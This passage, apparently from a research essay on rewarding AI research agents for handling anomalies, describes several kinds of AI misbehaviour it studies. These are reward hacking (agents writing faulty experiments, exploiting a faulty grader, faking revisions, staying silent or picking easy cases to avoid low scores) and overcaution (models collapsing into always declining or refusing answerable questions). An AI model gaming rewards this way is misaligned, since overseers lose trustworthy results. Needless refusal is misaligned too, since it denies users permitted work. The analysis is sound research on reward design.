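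A system that skips hypotheses it already considers likely can miss anomalies. Suppose earlier results raise its belief in a hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.9. The system will skip the hypothesis as already known, and so miss any test failure that would have contradicted what those results implied. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when evidence conflicts. Reserving some of the budget for testing confident predictions would reduce this risk.

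Surprise can also come from the text of a paper. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and perplexity measures how improbable it finds the text as a whole:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(wordᵢ | earlier words)),

where N is the number of words. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated the perplexity of more than two million abstracts published after the models' training data ended. Papers that a panel of scientists considered surprising had higher perplexity, as did those on lists of the year's breakthroughs. Reviewers of high-perplexity papers were less sure of their judgments and used more words such as "perhaps". The most perplexing papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work.

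Perplexity may therefore help someone decide which papers to read more closely, but it would make a poor reward. High perplexity can indicate either a breakthrough or a mistake, an agent could raise it by writing strangely, and in the humanities the least surprising work was the most celebrated.

### Why raw surprise leads to noise and bugs

A faulty experiment that raises a belief from 0.1 to 0.6 gets the same reward for surprise, 0.75 nats, as a real discovery that raises it by the same amount. Faults can easily cause a large share of the surprises. Suppose a system tests 500 hypotheses, has the right expectation for 450 of them, and gets the wrong result in 10% of its tests. It will get 45 false surprises from the 450 and 45 true ones from the other 50, so half of its surprises will be errors. Training the agent on this reward may teach it to write experiments that go wrong, much as Sakana's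 search found programs that exploited a faulty grader.

Researchers who build curious agents call a related difficulty the "noisy TV" problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games, and rewarded them only for failing to predict what would happen next. This worked surprisingly well. One version beat random play in 75% of the Atari games, because progress in a game usually brings new scenes. But the researchers also built a maze containing a television that showed random pictures when the agent changed the channel. Random pictures are always unpredictable, so an agent can keep earning the reward by changing the channel instead of exploring the maze.

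The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 1991. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, the agent earns a reward for prediction errors that shrink over time:

learning progress = earlier prediction error − later prediction error.

An agent rewarded for reducing its error gets 6 points if practice cuts the error from 10 to 4, but none if its error on television static stays at 10. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a shift from what surprises the agent to what it is coming to understand. Progress is not easy to measure, though, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still called robust exploration around such distractions an open problem.

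Learning progress deals with random noise but not with every artifact.

| Source of surprise | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Continues indefinitely | None on average |
| A regular fault, such as a heater that warms one edge of a plate | Continues until the agent learns the pattern | Paid while the agent learns the pattern |
| A real effect | Continues until the agent learns the pattern | Paid while the agent learns the pattern |

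The last two rows are the same because an agent can learn a regular fault as easily as a law of nature. It could learn to predict the warm edge perfectly and still think the compound speeds up the enzyme. The trainer needs to know the cause to reward the agent for telling the two apart.

### Rewarding tests and revisions

A process reward depends on the steps of an investigation as well as its result. Ríos-García and colleagues recommended rewarding the reasoning process after finding that agents seldom revised their hypotheses. However, an agent rewarded for each revision can start with a hypothesis it expects to fail and then abandon it, and an agent rewarded for each test can repeat easy tests that don't help distinguish between hypotheses.

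Rewarding Bayesian surprise at each step has a similar flaw. An agent whose stated belief goes from 0.1 to 0.6, back to 0.1 and up to 0.6 again collects 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.75 = 2.05 nats, although it ends up where a single change would have taken it. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) avoids this in the guessing game Twenty Questions by rewarding the change in the agent's belief in the true answer:

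reward at step t = ln(bₜ / bₜ₋₁),

where bₜ is the probability the agent gives to the true answer after step t. A rise from 0.1 to 0.6 earns 1.79, and a fall back to 0.1 costs 1.79. The steps add up to the logarithm of the final belief divided by the initial one, so changing back and forth gains nothing. The trainer has to know the true answer, as one does with a planted anomaly.

Even then, a reward based on the true answer can encourage lucky guesses. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an object hidden under one of four cups. After lifting two cups without finding the object, the agent should give each remaining cup a 50% chance. A judge who knows that the object is under cup 4 may reward the agent for naming cup 4 and penalise it for being unsure.

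Their method instead uses the simulator to calculate what the evidence supports at each step. With two cups left, the agent scores close to zero for lifting another cup and about −7 for naming one, even if the guess is right. The researchers trained three models that can read images and tested each on three sets of tasks, two of which were not used in training. Results improved for all nine combinations of model and task set. The trained models answered with sufficient evidence in 51%, 12% and 74% of attempts on the three sets, up from 8%, 0.4% and 36%.

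The training taught the models to act on what they had already written. When the evidence was insufficient and their own notes still listed several answers, the models committed to one on 3–68% of turns before training and on 0.1–2.2% afterwards. The training did not make them consistently better at stating which answers remained possible or at choosing informative steps.

That is useful because research agents often recognise a problem and carry on. But observations in these games are always accurate, and the list of possible answers always includes the right one. An anomaly is a reason to doubt one or both of those assumptions. The designers of a simulated laboratory with planted faults could calculate the probability of each cause in the same way, but not of a cause they had left out.

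Trainers can also reduce the reward for merely appearing to revise a conclusion by checking that a model's actions match its words. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models on questions that lacked necessary information, and used another model to judge whether the reasoning noted that information was missing. In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first states whether the question is answerable, and part of the reward depends on whether its reply matches that verdict.

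| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B: recognised the gap | Declined to answer | Qwen3-30B: recognised the gap | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary reward for declining | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

After training with the new method, Qwen3 was hardly better at recognising gaps than after ordinary training, but it acted on nearly every gap it recognised. Both models became slightly too cautious. The share of answerable questions they got right fell from 92% to 87% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93% for Qwen3.

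Training a model to judge whether a formula applies does not ensure that it can find the right one when the formula fails. Ran and colleagues added a reward for making this judgment correctly. On kinds of problem not used in training, discrimination was 25 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 55 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B than with the answer reward alone. But under every reward they tried, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on untrained problems where the formula failed rose by only 2–9 points.

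### Rewarding an accurate diagnosis

A trainer could instead ask the agent to assign probabilities to the possible causes of an anomaly, then reward it for how accurate those probabilities were once the cause is known. Nobody appears to have trained a model this way, so what follows is a proposal.

Suppose the agent divides its belief among three causes: a method fault that affects particular runs, such as a broken heater; a false auxiliary assumption, such as that a stock solution is pure; and a false core assumption. After a well-designed replication reveals the cause, the agent receives

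score = 1 − ½ Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability it gave to cause i, and yᵢ is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others. This is a version of the Brier score, which forecasters use. An agent that says 60% method, 10% auxiliary and 30% core scores 0.87 if the method was at fault and 0.57 if the core assumption was false. An agent that put 100% on the method would score 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

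The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent maximises its expected score by reporting what it believes. If its real beliefs are qᵢ, the expected score is

½ + ½ Σ qᵢ² − ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

Only the last term depends on what the agent reports, and it is smallest when the report matches the belief.

The next table assumes that 70% of anomalies come from the method, 20% from an auxiliary assumption and 10% from a core assumption.

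| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always say the core assumption is false | 0.10 |
| Always blame the method | 0.70 |
| Always report 70%, 20% and 10% | 0.77 |
| Study each anomaly and correctly give one cause 90% and the others 5% each | 0.91 |

An agent that always raises the alarm scores badly because it is usually wrong. An agent that always dismisses the anomaly is usually right, but it scores zero whenever the theory or an auxiliary assumption is at fault, so even an agent that only recites the base rates scores higher. In the last row, "correctly" means that the cause given a 90% probability is the true one nine times in ten. If the trainer rewarded only naming the right cause, an agent that thought the method was 60% likely to be at fault would say "method" and have no reason to mention a 30% chance that the theory was wrong.

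The scheme could fail in several ways. An agent could avoid bad scores by never mentioning anomalies, so the trainer should score silence as a forecast that nothing is wrong. The trainer should also pick anomalies at random for replication, because an agent that made the choice could select the easy ones. If several causes can be true at once, as in the worm experiment, the trainer should score a separate yes-or-no forecast for each. And if studying an anomaly reduces the agent's reward by more than the 0.14 it gains over reciting base rates, the agent will learn to recite them.

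The training runs should also vary the base rates, so the agent does not learn a threshold that suits only one laboratory. Another limit of the rule is that it rewards the agent for recognising that a core assumption is false but not for finding a better one.

The nearest existing method scores a model's confidence in its own answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, by Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses it as a comparison. The reward is

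C − (C − q)²,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 80% confidence scores −0.64, and one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

Arora and colleagues trained models to choose between attempting a task and taking a safe option, such as admitting that they don't know. The reward was 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and a value c between 0 and 1 for the safe option. An agent that maximises this reward should attempt the task whenever its chance of success exceeds c. However, standard training often produced an agent that always took the safe option. In a maze task, this happened at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards, while at 0.1 the agent almost never took the safe option.

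The cause lies in how the training works. Once a model takes the safe option almost every time, it rarely tries anything else, and the signal that could change its behaviour shrinks towards zero. The researchers' alternative was to maximise

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln(1 − P(error)),

which keeps a strong signal even when success has become rare. On a set of difficult maths problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79% to 9% and lowered the success rate by only three points. In the game Minesweeper, a setting of c = 0.5 reduced errors from 17% to 6% and raised successes from 67% to 77%.

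Training with a proper scoring rule could have the same problem. The rule guarantees that honest probabilities score highest on average, but training may still not reach them. Anyone who tries the proposal should check whether the agent gives the same forecast every time.

### Do the gains carry over?

A trainer can plant anomalies in only a few fields, so the approach is worthwhile only if an agent can apply what it learns there to other fields. Several experiments tested related skills on material outside the training set.

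| Study | Training material | New material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Zhao and Song | Maths, 10% of it unanswerable | Unanswerable factual questions | One model declined 99%, compared with 9% after ordinary training |
| Gu and colleagues | Mainly maths with missing information | Questions on history, science and medical diagnosis, mixed with maths | Qwen3 declined 72%, up from 21% |
| Arora and colleagues | Maths with the option to decline | Unanswerable questions in history, medicine and other fields | 0.68 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.59 for a similar model |
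| Ran and colleagues | Paired problems with a reward for the right verdict | Untrained physical relationships | Discrimination 25 and 55 points higher than with the answer reward |
| Sin and colleagues | Games with a hidden answer | Two unfamiliar sets of visual tasks | Every model improved |

The 99% is less impressive than it looks because the answerable questions in that study came from maths and physics. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would have got the same score. Arora and colleagues' measure is more informative because it penalises needless refusals.

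Together these results suggest that a model can learn to stop when it lacks the information it needs, and that it carries this habit over to subjects it wasn't trained on. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to choose between declining, asking for the missing fact, and giving an answer conditional on it.

None of these experiments trained a research agent on unexpected results in a long investigation. A missing premise is easier to deal with than an anomaly, because the question contains everything the model needs to recognise it. An agent that gets a contradictory result has to design an experiment to find out what went wrong. All the models were small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may gain more or less from the same training.

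### When to leave an anomaly and log it

An agent that investigates every anomaly will not finish its work. Follow-up is worthwhile when

p × d × V > C,

where p is the chance that the anomaly reflects something important, d is the chance that the follow-up would reveal it, V is the value of finding out, and C is the cost. Suppose an important finding would save 50 hours of later work, and a four-hour experiment has an 80% chance of revealing it. If p is 15%, the follow-up is worth six hours on average, so the agent should run it. If p is 5%, it is worth only two hours, and the agent should leave the anomaly for now.

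The right balance varies greatly between fields. Rerunning code is quick and inexpensive, but in biomedical research each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, as *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out. Asking for more checks can therefore be wasteful. Agents in Cui's study generally requested more repeats as false results became more common, but a repeat helps only if the agent picks the right result to check.

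Anomalies that affect later work, such as the chromosome errors in Hunt's control mice, deserve more attention because V is larger. An anomaly suggesting that an agent is affecting real people or systems is a reason to stop, however much effort a follow-up would take.

If the agent sets an anomaly aside, it should record what it expected, what it saw, the conditions, how likely it thinks each possible cause is, and what would make the anomaly worth revisiting. Zitnik and colleagues similarly want AI systems to keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. Writing an entry takes almost no effort and lets a later reader notice a pattern.

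Weak anomalies can add up to a strong case. For Mythos 5, the signs that the internet was real should have added up in this way. An agent should therefore review its log at regular intervals and whenever a new anomaly involves the same material or method as an earlier one.

Rewarding every log entry would fill the logs with trivia. A trainer could instead investigate a random sample of the entries and use the rule above to score the probabilities the agent recorded. The sample would also show what share of the neglected anomalies were real. The 2004 laboratory study could not determine this share for the 69 contrary results that its scientists never followed up.
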